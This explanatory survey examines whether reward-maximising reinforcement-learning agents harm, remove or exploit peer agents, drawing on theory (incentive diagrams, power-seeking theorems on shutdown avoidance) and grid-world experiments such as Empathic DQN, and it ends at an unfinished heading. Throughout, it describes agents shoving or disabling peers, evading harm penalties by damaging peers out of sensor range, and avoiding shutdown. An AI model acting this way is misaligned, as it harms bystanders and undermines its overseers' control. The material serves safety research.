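# Do agents trained only to maximise reward harm or use the other agents around them? Evidence from simulated robots, and what prevents it

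## What the question asks, and how an answer could be tested

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, using a numerical score instead of instructions. Engineers use it to produce controllers for robots, vehicles and game characters, many of which share their space with other machines, people or animals. Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital corridor gets one point for reaching the ward and nothing for anything else. A second robot has stopped halfway along, and the gap beside it is too narrow to pass through. The delivery robot can wait, take a longer route, or shove the other robot aside. If it shoves, its score is the same as if the obstacle were a cardboard box. The question is whether agents with rewards like this learn to shove, and whether they go further and disable a machine that keeps getting in the way, or shelter behind it.

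### Reward, return and policy

An agent is the thing that chooses actions, here the robot's control program. At each moment it receives an observation, such as the distances to nearby surfaces, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. After each action it receives a number called the reward. In the standard problem, as described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the goal is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The sum an agent actually collects in one run of the task, or episode, is its return.

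Later rewards usually count for less. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor, written γ and set a little below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives after 100 steps adds only about 0.37 to the return. The delivery robot therefore gets a higher return by arriving sooner, even though no one added a separate reward for speed.

The agent starts without full knowledge of how the world works or what earns points, so it has to explore (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021, *Be Considerate*). It tries actions, some of them at random, and training shifts the policy towards the actions that led to higher returns. If shoving got the robot to the ward earlier in enough of those trials, shoving becomes more likely. A reward-maximising agent is any agent whose behaviour came from this process, including the many that did not find the best policy available.

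Once several agents act in the same world, the usual model is the Markov game, which *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) credits to a 1994 paper by Littman. The agents share one state of the world. They all act, their joint action and some chance determine the next state, and each agent receives a reward of its own. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) gives the quantity that agent i learns to maximise, which in slightly simplified notation is

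Rᵢ = E[ rᵢ(a₀, s₀) + γ rᵢ(a₁, s₁) + γ² rᵢ(a₂, s₂) + … ]

Here s is the state at each step, a is the list of everyone's actions, rᵢ is agent i's own reward, and E is the average over chance. The formula does not include the other agents' rewards. A peer, meaning any other agent in the same space, matters only through the effect of its body and actions on agent i's own rewards, and a box matters in the same way. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that if the peers follow fixed policies, they only make the world less predictable for the learner.

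Designers can change this by giving a team of robots a single shared reward, as they often do and as in *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation* (2025). Wrecking a teammate then lowers every member's reward, but only as far as it lowers the team's score. A dent that doesn't affect the teammate's work doesn't reduce anyone's reward.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrated the general worry with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over. Amodei and colleagues argued that a reward covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", so an agent might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage. A designer can subtract points for breaking the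 vase, but the robot could damage many other things, and it may not be feasible to list them all. Among other remedies, Amodei and colleagues discussed penalising change to the environment in general, an idea that later became known as an impact measure. They also remarked that side effects are only a proxy for the real concern, harm to the interests of other agents.

That was an argument from examples, with experiments proposed but not run. Replacing the vase with a second robot also adds possibilities that the original example lacks, because a robot could compete for the charging dock or jump out of the way.

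### Four behaviours that are easy to confuse

Collateral harm is harm to a peer that neither raises nor lowers the agent's return. For example, a delivery robot might swing its trailer round a corner and clip the sensor mast of a parked machine, but arrive at the same time as it would have without the contact. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives through a puddle at full speed and soaks pedestrians. The car drives fast to minimise travel time, but soaking the pedestrians has no effect on that time.

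Removal means pushing aside, disabling or eliminating a peer because the agent does better without it. For example, an agent might shove the stopped robot into a side room, or tip over a robot competing for the same charging dock.

An agent uses a peer when it gains from the peer's body. A small robot might wedge a larger one in an automatic door to keep the door open, or stay behind it in a crowd so that the larger robot takes the collisions. Use is harmful when it leaves the peer worse off, but a peer may lose nothing when another robot follows behind it. Harmful use and removal together make up instrumental harm, which is harm to a peer that raises the agent's own return.

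Forced yielding can happen without contact. For example, the delivery robot may keep its speed and drive straight at an oncoming machine, which has to brake and back into a doorway to avoid a collision. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a mild real case, in which autonomous cars in Boston, programmed not to hit obstacles, stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The developers later added the information that a car can edge forward to startle the birds. This is a sensible fix for gulls, but the same manoeuvre would put a heavily loaded robot that brakes slowly at real risk.

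Moral philosophers have worked on part of this division for decades. McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, takes from Warren Quinn a distinction between exploiting a victim, which means profiting from the victim's presence, and removing a victim who is an obstacle. In McMahan's own example, a fugitive must cross a narrow, wobbly bridge on which a hiker is standing. Shaking the bridge to make her fall is removal, whereas if the fugitive runs across foreseeing that she will fall, her fall is a side effect. Quinn suggested that exploiting a victim is harder to justify than removing one. The question about trained agents does not depend on that moral ranking, but the causal difference applies to them too. An agent that uses a peer needs it to be there, while an agent that removes a peer would have done at least as well if the peer had never been there.

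The problem of closeness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* calls it, also carries over. Some harms are so closely tied to the means that it is hard to say whether they are part of it. The delivery robot gains from the free floor but not from denting the other machine, so it is unclear whether the dent is collateral. Quinn's answer was that the harm itself need not be useful, as long as the agent involves the victim in something that serves the agent's purpose. The same rule works here. If the robot gains by moving its peer, and moving the peer damages it, the damage counts as instrumental. The harm to the soaked pedestrians is not instrumental, because the car gains nothing from doing anything to them.

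### What harm means for a machine

A robot can be harmed without feeling anything. It can suffer damage, such as a bent wheel. If it has a task, it can lose return by finishing late. It can also lose the ability to act, for example when it is lying on its side or shut in a room, even if its motors still work. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose that a considerate agent should protect the future return and continued agency of others. In one of their examples, which involves no contact, an agent takes a tool from a shed and carries it for a whole shift, long after it has finished using it, while others who need the tool cannot work.

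All of these are losses relative to some alternative. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares how well off the affected party is with how well off it would have been had the agent taken a default action. The harm is max{0, U(default) − U(actual)}, averaged over what might have happened under the default, where U measures the party's welfare. The result depends on which default is chosen. Suppose a second robot would have completed ten deliveries if the first had stayed in its dock and eight if the first had waited in the corridor, but completes seven after the first shoves it. The harm is three deliveries if the default is staying in the dock, but only one if the default is waiting in the corridor.

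Averages can also hide harm. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. A second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both leave 80% alive, but out of every 100 patients, the second kills 10 who would have recovered without it. A peer's average return could likewise stay level while the agent sharply lowers it in some episodes and accidentally raises it in others. Simulated evidence has an advantage here because a simulator can replay the same episode with the same random numbers and a different action, whereas nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient.

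*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts the counterfactual account of harm with causal accounts, on which a decision harms someone if it causes the harm. If a robot flattens a peer that a third robot would have flattened a moment later anyway, its decision counts as harmful only on a causal account. The difference is small for most experiments on trained agents, but it can matter in a crowded arena.

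An agent can harm or use another without malice, or even a concept of the other agent. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) trained a simulated robot that shared a grid with a cat. The robot's input was a five-by-five block of numbers in which floor was 0, the robot itself was 1 and the cat was −1. A policy can learn what tends to happen near a −1 without representing it as something that can be harmed. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a real case in South Korea, in which a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and caught it. Language-model agents may well describe the peer in words, but those in *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) acted against a peer that was in their way without any instruction to misbehave.

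### A test with four conditions

The test below is a way of analysing experiments, constructed to tell these behaviours apart. It is not an established protocol. Few studies test for these behaviours directly, and much of the evidence comes from studies run for other reasons, so the test mostly helps to show what a given experiment leaves open.

The experimenter switches off learning in one trained policy and runs it many times from matched starting points in four versions of the same scene. For each run, they record the agent's return, path and contacts, and the peer's state.

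| Condition | Takes up space | Moves by itself | Gives way to a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer present | yes | yes | yes |
| Peer absent | no | no | no |
| Peer fixed in place | yes | no | no |
| Inert body of equal size and mass | yes | no | yes |

Comparing runs with and without the peer shows how the peer affects the agent's return. A higher return with the peer present suggests that the agent is using it. A lower return means the peer is an obstacle, so the agent could gain by removing it, but does not show that the agent did so. Equal returns are ambiguous, because the peer may have been irrelevant or the agent may have removed it so easily that its return did not suffer. Only the record of the peer's condition can show which happened.

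Anchoring the peer to the floor shows how much the agent depended on the peer moving. If the delivery robot's return falls sharply, it had relied on the peer getting out of the way, either by driving off or by being pushed. Replacing the peer with the inert body separates those two explanations. An agent that relied on forcing the peer to yield will hit the body more often than it hit the live peer, because the body never dodges. An agent that simply pushes things will push the body as it pushed the peer, and will do better than it did against the anchored peer. If the agent disables the live peer but drives around the inert body, it has learned something about what peers do, perhaps that they come back. If the agent used the peer as a shield and the inert body works equally well, the agent needed only the peer's bulk.

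The inert body must look like the peer to the agent's sensors, or the policy may be responding to a difference in appearance. In the grid with the cat, for example, the inert body would also have to appear as −1. The anchored peer must leave some route open, or every policy will fail.

A collision in the peer-present runs shows very little on its own. The agent may have slipped or failed to see the peer, or the peer may have driven into it. The contact may also have slowed the agent down. Many moves during training are deliberately random. Bussmann and colleagues started their robot on entirely random actions and reduced the share to 1% over the first million steps, so a crash early in that schedule is not evidence of what the robot learned.

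The formal definition closest to this test is the definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not have lit the fire if he had been guaranteed the money anyway, but he would still have lit it if the car was certain to be lost anyway. So he intended to get the money but did not intend to destroy the car. The behavioural version of the definition can be applied without access to the agent's thoughts, by fixing an outcome in advance and observing whether the agent acts differently. In the corridor, the experimenter can guarantee a clear path by parking the second robot in an alcove before the run begins. A delivery robot that shoved the other robot only to clear its path then has no reason to touch it.

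This inference is sound only for agents that adapt well to changed conditions, and a frozen policy may not. Ward and colleagues discuss CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally sits at the far right of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end of the level. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course. A delivery robot that had met only agile peers might likewise ram an anchored one because nothing in its training resembled it. The ramming would be a hazard, but it would not show that ramming increases the robot's reward. To test that, the experimenter has to train a new policy in each of the four conditions and compare the rewards the policies receive. In the corridor, the answer will depend on the length of the detour and how much reward the robot loses through contact.

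## When theory predicts that an agent will harm or use a peer

### The corridor in numbers

Suppose the delivery robot earns 20 points for reaching the ward and loses 1 point for every step. The direct route takes 6 steps, for a return of 14 if the corridor is empty. If the stopped robot is on that route, pushing it aside adds one step and lowers the return to 13. Waiting for it to leave adds three steps, for a return of 11. The long way round takes 12 steps, for a return of 8.

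A robot that maximises return will push, since denting the other robot doesn't reduce its reward. These sums leave out discounting, but a mild discount (γ = 0.99) increases the advantage of pushing over waiting from 2 points to about 2.2.

Suppose that each push has a 25% chance of damaging the peer, and that the designers subtract a harm penalty L whenever it does. Pushing then returns 13 − 0.25L on average. Waiting still returns 11, so the robot waits if L exceeds 8. A penalty of 10 is therefore enough if the peer will eventually move, but not if it has broken down and never will. In that case waiting is useless and the best alternative is the detour, so the robot pushes unless L exceeds 20. If there is no detour either, its only alternative is to refuse the job, and if refusing scores 0, it pushes unless L exceeds 52.

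| Best alternative to pushing | Return | Pushing stops paying once L exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the peer to leave | 11 | 8 |
| Take the detour | 8 | 20 |
| Refuse the job | 0 | 52 |

The general condition is that harming the peer pays as long as

p × L < R(harm) − R(best alternative)

where p is the chance of damage, R(harm) is the return from the harmful action before any penalty, and R(best alternative) is the most the agent can get without harming anyone. The right-hand side is what restraint costs the agent. It varies from scene to scene, whereas designers usually fix L in advance. If they tested L = 10 only with peers that drove off after three steps, they would see no pushing at all. A robot that had learned the best response to every situation would still push a broken-down machine, which is the one least able to get out of the way.

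Raising the value of the delivery has a similar effect. If the ward is worth 100 points and there is no detour, the penalty has to exceed 372. A robot also loses more by holding back when resources are scarce, because if it is competing for the only charging dock, it has nowhere else to go. Grid-world experiments have tested whether aggression rises with scarcity. The penalty must also be larger when damage is rare. At a 5% chance of damage, the thresholds in the table become 40, 100 and 260. These higher thresholds are reasonable if L is meant to be the true cost of a repair, since a push that seldom breaks anything does less harm on average, but they are a problem if the designers wanted the robot never to push.

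The same inequality applies when the robot uses a peer. If wedging a peer in an automatic door saves the robot 4 steps and damages the peer one time in four, the robot gains from wedging as long as L is below 16. Forced yielding is harder to deter with a penalty for damage. If the peer reliably backs out of the corridor whenever the robot keeps coming, driving straight at it gives the robot the full 14, and the penalty has no effect because the peer loses time but isn't damaged.

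With no penalty, a robot trained separately in each condition of the four-condition test would earn a return of 14 with the peer absent, 13 with the peer present, 8 with the peer anchored and 13 with an inert body in the peer's place. The returns with the peer present and with the inert body are equal because the robot pushes the peer exactly as it would push a box.

### Which effects on a peer serve the reward

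Designers seldom know all these numbers, but they often know what affects what. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, work from that knowledge alone. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and separate kinds of node stand for the agent's decision D, its utility U (here the return) and everything else. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can change its utility by way of X. The formal definition imagines that a different decision d had affected X but nothing else. There is an incentive if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent observes,

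E[ U with X as d would have made it ] ≠ E[ U ]

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from D through X to U. In the corridor, the robot's choice affects the peer's position, which affects the arrival time, which affects the return, so the diagram allows an incentive to control where the peer is. The choice also affects the peer's sensor mast, but no arrow leads from the mast to the return, so there is no incentive to control the mast. This holds even if every optimal policy breaks it, because the definition excludes side effects.

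The diagram's distinction is nearly the same as the one between instrumental and collateral harm, but the two differ when a harm is closely tied to the means. If the shove bends the peer's wheel, the diagram shows the peer's position as the thing controlled and the bent wheel as a side effect, whereas the bent wheel is instrumental harm under Quinn's rule. To make the diagram match the rule, an analyst has to treat "peer shoved aside" as a single variable.

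*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, explains why the path needs both halves, using the example of a chess program. The program often has an incentive to capture its opponent's queen. It would gain even more if the opponent resigned immediately, but it has no control incentive over the resignation if it cannot make that happen. Likewise, the delivery robot would gain if the hospital sold the other robot, but nothing it can do leads to a sale. It may well be able to make the other robot brake, however. In forced yielding, the path runs through the peer's own decision, so the robot can have an incentive to control what the peer does without touching it.

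A harm penalty adds an arrow from the peer's damage to the return. This gives the robot an incentive to control the damage, normally by keeping it low. In practice, the penalty is probably calculated from a damage report, so the path from damage to return also passes through the report. The robot can then avoid the penalty and still damage the peer if it can push where no sensor registers the contact.

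Everitt and colleagues show another kind of repair for a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Such a system may change users' opinions to make their clicks easier to get. If the designers instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user, changing the user's opinions no longer brings any reward. In the corridor, the designers could similarly reward the robot according to the arrival time predicted for its route if it left the peer untouched. Pushing the peer would then not increase the robot's reward. The prediction would have to be accurate, since errors in the model would create new ways to gain reward.

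The diagrams do not measure how strong an incentive is. A path in a diagram means that some set of numbers would produce an incentive, but the actual numbers may not. If the detour took 7 steps, the corridor diagram would look the same, but the robot could get the same return from the detour as from pushing the peer. An incentive to control a peer also need not be harmful, since a robot might clear its way by recharging the peer's flat battery. The analysis covers only a single decision. Choosing a whole policy in advance counts as one decision, so the analysis applies to the corridor, but it is harder to apply when the peer changes its behaviour in response to the robot. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in their diagrams.

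### From an ideal agent to a trained one

So far we have assumed an ideal robot, which finds the best available policy. A trained robot learns to push only if further conditions are met.

An agent can learn to shove a peer only if the simulator lets them collide and keeps running afterwards. In many simple simulations, agents pass through one another or a rule stops them before they touch. Others end the episode at the first collision. Good behaviour in these simulations is not evidence of restraint, because the agent may have had no way to misbehave.

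An agent has to come across a harmful action while exploring before it can learn to use it. If a robot with five possible moves has to press forward four times in a row to shift a heavy peer, purely random moves will manage it about once in 625 attempts. The robot will easily find that sequence in a long training run, but it may never find a longer one, such as luring a peer onto a ramp and tipping it over. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case. It imagines an agent with 10^(10^10) actions, only two of which, each available at one particular place, lead to two of the destinations. An optimal agent would use those two actions whenever they were worth using, but a learning agent is very unlikely to discover them in any reasonable time.

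The harmful action also has to increase the agent's net reward under the conditions of training. A collision can slow the agent down, knock it off balance or damage its body. Early in training, a clumsy push may delay the robot by 6 steps instead of 1, which makes pushing worse than waiting. Before the robot has practised enough to push with little delay, training may make it less likely to push at all.

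Finally, the peer must be unable to retaliate, or its retaliation must reduce the agent's reward by less than the harm increases it. Suppose the other robot shoves back 40% of the time and each shove delays the delivery robot by 5 steps. The expected loss is 2 points, which equals the advantage that pushing had over waiting. If the peer shoved back slightly more often, waiting would be the better policy even without a penalty for harm.

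Repeated meetings can do the same work as retaliation on the spot. Say the two robots meet in the corridor again and again, and after each meeting there is a probability δ of another. The peer moves off after three steps as before, unless the delivery robot has ever pushed it. From then on it braces itself across the corridor and forces the detour every time. A robot that always waits gets 11 per meeting. One that pushes gets 13 once and 8 at every later meeting. Waiting is better when

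11 / (1 − δ) > 13 + 8δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ > 0.4. Game theorists have proved much more general versions of this result, known as folk theorems, in which sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation because each would lose more later than it could gain now.

A peer that learns can also learn to give way, which rewards the agent for pushing it. If a single push teaches the peer to clear the corridor before the delivery robot arrives, the robot collects 13 at the first meeting and 14 at every later one, and no value of δ makes waiting better. Restraint becomes the better choice only when the peer's response to harm reduces the agent's reward. If blocking the corridor also reduces the peer's own immediate reward, the peer will keep doing it only if it gains more in the long run, for example because other robots then stop pushing it.

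The agent can learn to avoid those later losses only if they count towards the return it is trained on. If each episode contains one meeting and the return is reset afterwards, training only compares 13 with 11. When the peer becomes harder to push in later episodes, the robot adapts, but ordinary training would not have rewarded it for preventing that change. To learn restraint for its later benefits, the robot needs a return that spans meetings and some record of how it treated the peer before.

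### What the power-seeking theorems add

The corridor result depends on one particular reward. Another line of theory asks what holds for most rewards an agent might have. Some goals, such as staying operational or having resources, are useful for almost any other goal. Turner and colleagues turned this idea into theorems about optimal policies, using a measure they call POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V(s, γ) − R(s) ]

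Here R is a randomly drawn reward function, V(s, γ) is the largest return an agent with that reward function can expect from state s, and E is the average over the draws. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent does not control where it starts, and the factor in front converts the total into an amount per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state, which it can never leave, has a POWER of 2/3 because the agent can take the better of two draws.

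The main argument works by swapping rewards. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left, to one room where it can stay for good, or right, to a choice of two such rooms. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the left room's reward with that of one room on the right makes right better. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, and the second room on the right means that some reward functions favour right without having a partner that favours left. Turner and colleagues prove that this argument works whenever the options after one action include a copy of the options after the other, under some conditions on how the paths connect. An agent that is shut down stays in a single state, while one that keeps running can usually reach many states where it could stay. So for most reward functions, the policies that maximise average reward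 over the long run avoid shutdown.

The theorems don't settle whether an optimal agent would destroy a peer that stands in its way. Turner and colleagues note that in a room with a vase, their result suggests that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it removes options. Breaking a peer usually can't be undone either, so destroying one would be optimal for most reward functions only if the peer was closing off more options than its destruction would. But this reasoning averages over rewards that depend on every feature of the world, including the condition of the vase. The delivery robot's reward ignores the condition of its peer, so a tendency among most reward functions gives little assurance that the robot would leave the peer intact.

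Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. Their theorems concern optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Even there, the action with more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, an action leads to a POWER of 3/4 instead of 2/3 but is optimal for only a third of the randomly drawn reward functions.

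Later work relaxes the assumption that agents are optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that a range of decision procedures tend to seek power if they are retargetable, which roughly means that changing a procedure's goal can redirect it to a different outcome. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its behaviour in training and then faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. If the agent could reach n states that it can keep returning to, and it gives enough weight to future rewards, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals consistent with its training behaviour lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least nine goals in ten.

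That figure depends on two conditions: the learned goal is picked at random from the compatible ones, and the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state seen in training. A hospital robot that can drive back to a familiar corridor does not meet the second condition. Krakovna and Kramar also caution that an agent may not learn to optimise its training reward at all. Their result is about an agent's own survival, so it applies to peers mainly where a peer can switch the agent off.

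In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) points out that the theorems in this literature assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, and also assume a good deal about the situations it faces. The second assumption is the more serious limit here, because reward-maximising agents are trained on exactly such sums. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power useful for most goals can rank every pair of options, so in many situations we can't use the fact that power is useful to predict what an agent will do unless we know something about its goals. He finds the prediction that agents will pursue power stronger for those with a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A delivery robot has no such chance, so the corridor calculation is a better guide to what it will do.

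### Two agents with unrelated goals

All these theorems treat the world as one agent's environment. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) extended POWER to two agents and computed it in a grid world, a simulation in which agents move between square cells. Agent H stands for a human and Agent A for a powerful AI. H first learns a separate policy for each of many random reward functions, while A moves at random. H's policies are then fixed, and A learns against each of them, again with many reward functions. For each arrangement of the two agents, an agent's POWER is the return it can expect, averaged over all the pairs of reward functions.

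In the main experiments, the reward functions of H and A were statistically independent, so neither agent had a built-in reason to help or hinder the other. The maze had 31 open cells, which gives 961 arrangements when the agents can share a cell and 930 when they cannot. Harris and Suo measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER across these arrangements. A negative correlation means that arrangements good for one agent tended to be bad for the other.

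| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The agents' POWER conflicted in all four cases, but physical blocking made the conflict milder for short-sighted agents and worse for far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood side by side, because each took away one of the other's next moves. This gave them a shared interest in keeping apart, which reduced their conflict. In one arrangement, where A stood in a corridor next to H, blocking cut H's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640. When A stood at a junction further away, blocking cut it only from 0.653 to 0.651.

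The far-sighted agents conflicted more sharply because of a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. A's POWER was highest in the arrangements where it could trap H there, and H's POWER was low in those arrangements. Harris and Suo report, without publishing the data, that this pattern appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. Trapping H takes A some moves now and benefits it over many later ones, so a short-sighted agent has no reason to do it.

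These numbers measure the value of positions, not how often A trapped H, and an average can be high because of an option that is worth taking under only some reward functions. The set-up also favours A. H learned while A moved at random, and H could not adapt or retaliate afterwards, so the set-up guaranteed the last condition for learned harm.

The rewards were also unusual. Each agent received a separate random reward for every combination of the two positions, so each agent's moves changed the rewards the other could reach. A delivery robot's reward, by contrast, depends only on its own position, and in a wide building its peer's position might not matter. The correlations are therefore more useful as evidence that unrelated goals can produce conflict than as an estimate of how much conflict to expect between real robots. Harris and Suo describe their findings as existence proofs drawn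 from anecdotal examples.

When the two agents had identical rewards, the conflict disappeared and their POWER values matched exactly. Between those extremes, on a smaller grid of nine cells, their POWER values stayed negatively correlated until the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2. That threshold depends on how the experimenters mixed shared and independent rewards, and they measured it on a grid where the agents could pass through each other.

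## Grid-world experiments with bystanders and rivals

Harris and Suo calculated what positions in a grid were worth to two agents. Other researchers have trained agents in similar grids and recorded what the agents did to each other, though few set out to study harm. Bussmann and colleagues' experiment with the robot and the cat came closest to testing for it directly. The best-known experiments with rivals were meant to model how self-interested individuals compete for shared resources.

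### The robot and the cat

The robot's only task is to keep working. It earns 1 point for every step it survives, up to 500 steps per episode. At each step it can move one cell in any of four directions or stay still. The cat has the same options and chooses among them at random. When they collide, the one that was above or to the right injures the other. An injured robot stops working and the episode ends. An injured cat leaves the grid.

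The reward takes no account of the cat. Bussmann and colleagues first trained the robot with a standard deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from each available action. This robot harmed the cat more often than versions trained to consider the cat, and it survived longer. The two results are connected because getting rid of the cat removes the only danger in the grid.

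Injuries to the cat are better described as removal than as side effects and collateral harms, the terms Bussmann and colleagues use. The robot survives longer once the cat has gone, and it has no destination, so it doesn't hit the cat on the way to something else.

The experiment has no control to show how many of the collisions were removals. Some may have been accidents, since a few of the robot's moves stayed random throughout training. Others may have come from indifference, if the robot was already safe and had no reason to steer away. Training a second robot beside a cat that cannot injure it would help distinguish these explanations. If that robot hit the cat just as often, indifference would be enough to explain the collisions, but if it hit the cat much less often, the danger must have been the reason.

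The result also depends on the collision rule, which Bussmann and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. A robot that approaches from above or from the right can hit the cat at no risk to itself. If every collision damaged both of them, the robot would do better to avoid the cat.

For comparison, Bussmann and colleagues trained a DQN that lost 100 points whenever it harmed the cat, and it harmed the cat less often. The inequality from the corridor example shows why 100 points might be enough. Without discounting, a robot gains from hitting the cat only if this adds more than 100 steps to its expected survival. With a discount factor of 0.99, even 1 point per step forever is worth only 100 points, so the penalty would cancel anything the robot could gain. With a discount factor of 0.999, however, 500 steps are worth about 394 points, and a robot that expected the cat to injure it soon could still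 gain by hitting it first.

### Swapping places with the cat

The remedy that Bussmann and colleagues proposed, Empathic DQN, does not need a penalty for each kind of harm. It uses two networks. The first learns the ordinary value of each action to the robot. After each move, the program builds an imaginary state in which the robot and the cat have swapped places, and the first network estimates how good that state would be for the robot. The second network, which chooses the robot's actions, learns a weighted average of the two values:

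β × [ r + γ max Q(s′) ] + (1 − β) × γ max Q(s′ swapped)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and Q is the first network's estimate for an action, with the maximum taken over actions. The weight β sets how selfish the robot is. At β = 1 the robot is an ordinary DQN, and at β = 0 it considers only what it takes to be the cat's interests.

Suppose the robot can either move to the cell directly above the cat, ready to strike, or keep its distance. Suppose also that being above the cat is worth 40 points to the robot and being at a distance is worth 35. If the robot above the cat swapped places with it, the robot would be directly below the cat and likely to get hurt, so the swapped state is worth only 5. At a distance, swapping changes little and the value stays at 35. An ordinary robot moves in to strike, because 40 is more than 35. For a robot with a selfishness of β = 0.5, being above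 the cat is worth 22.5 and being at a distance is still worth 35, so it keeps away. With these numbers, a robot with a selfishness above about 0.86 would still strike.

In the experiment, the less selfish the robots were, the less they harmed the cat. The less selfish robots also learned more slowly and did worse at surviving, although they eventually learned to survive without harming the cat. These results are averages over five training runs for each setting, in one small world.

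The program also had help that a real robot would lack. Bussmann and colleagues told it which object was the other agent and wrote the code for swapping places by hand. The swap worked even when the cat was outside the robot's field of view, so it relied on information the robot's sensors did not provide. The method handled only one other agent at a time.

A deeper limitation is that the robot judges the cat's situation by its own experience. This works here because the robot and the cat can hurt each other in the same way. A robot too heavy for the cat to injure would never learn that the cat's position is dangerous, so swapping places would not protect the cat. The method can also count something as good for the cat when the cat doesn't want it. In an example from Bussmann and colleagues, a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall, which is no use to a cat.

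Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, make a similar criticism of Empathic DQN, that it assumes both agents have similar tasks. They tested it in a grid where the robot can free a person trapped in a vat by smashing the vat. The robot earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.01 per step. In one layout, an ordinary DQN freed the person in 98.7% of the episodes at the end of training, because the vat stood on the shortest route. In another layout the vat stood to one side, and the same kind of agent never freed anyone. Empathic DQN also did poorly when a rescue required a detour. The test measured helping rather than harming, but a low rate of harm in a single layout could be misleading in the same way.

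Bussmann and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the robot shared nine batteries with a person who moved at random. Each agent earned 1 point for its first battery, 0.9 for its second, and so on. A robot that took all nine would earn 5.4 points, but a five-four split would earn the pair 7.4 in total. The ordinary robot hoarded batteries. Setting the robot's selfishness to 0.5 produced the most equal division, and at 0.25 it took fewer than the person. The hoarding is collateral harm because the robot gains from having the batteries, not from the person's lack of them.

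### Damage that comes from clumsiness

Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021), in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, trained agents in SafeLife, a grid filled with patterns of living cells that survive or die depending on their neighbours. The agent had to build patterns in marked places and then reach an exit. It neither gained nor lost points for disturbing the green cells already there, but destroying them sometimes helped because they could block its way. Like bystanders, the green cells take up space and can change without the agent's involvement, though they are not agents.

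Burden and colleagues tested each trained agent on 13,000 episodes. They scored damage to the green cells from 0 (no damage) to 1 (all destroyed). The table shows results for DQN and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common training method.

| Agent | Tasks passed | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 9.7% | 0.69 |
| DQN, 5 million steps | 4.3% | 0.23 |
| DQN, 30 million steps | 29.9% | 0.25 |
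| PPO, 5 million steps | 68.2% | 0.32 |
| PPO, 30 million steps | 70.9% | 0.24 |

More training improved performance but had no consistent effect on safety. All the trained agents did much less damage than the random one, which suggests that much of the destruction came from wandering. PPO agents did little damage in episodes where they earned the maximum reward, and the most damage in episodes where they earned a middling reward. Burden and colleagues suspect that the agent only partly knew what to do in those middling episodes. The damage score counts cells destroyed because they were in the way together with cells destroyed by accident, so it doesn't measure how much of the harm was instrumental.

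### Rivals for the same apples

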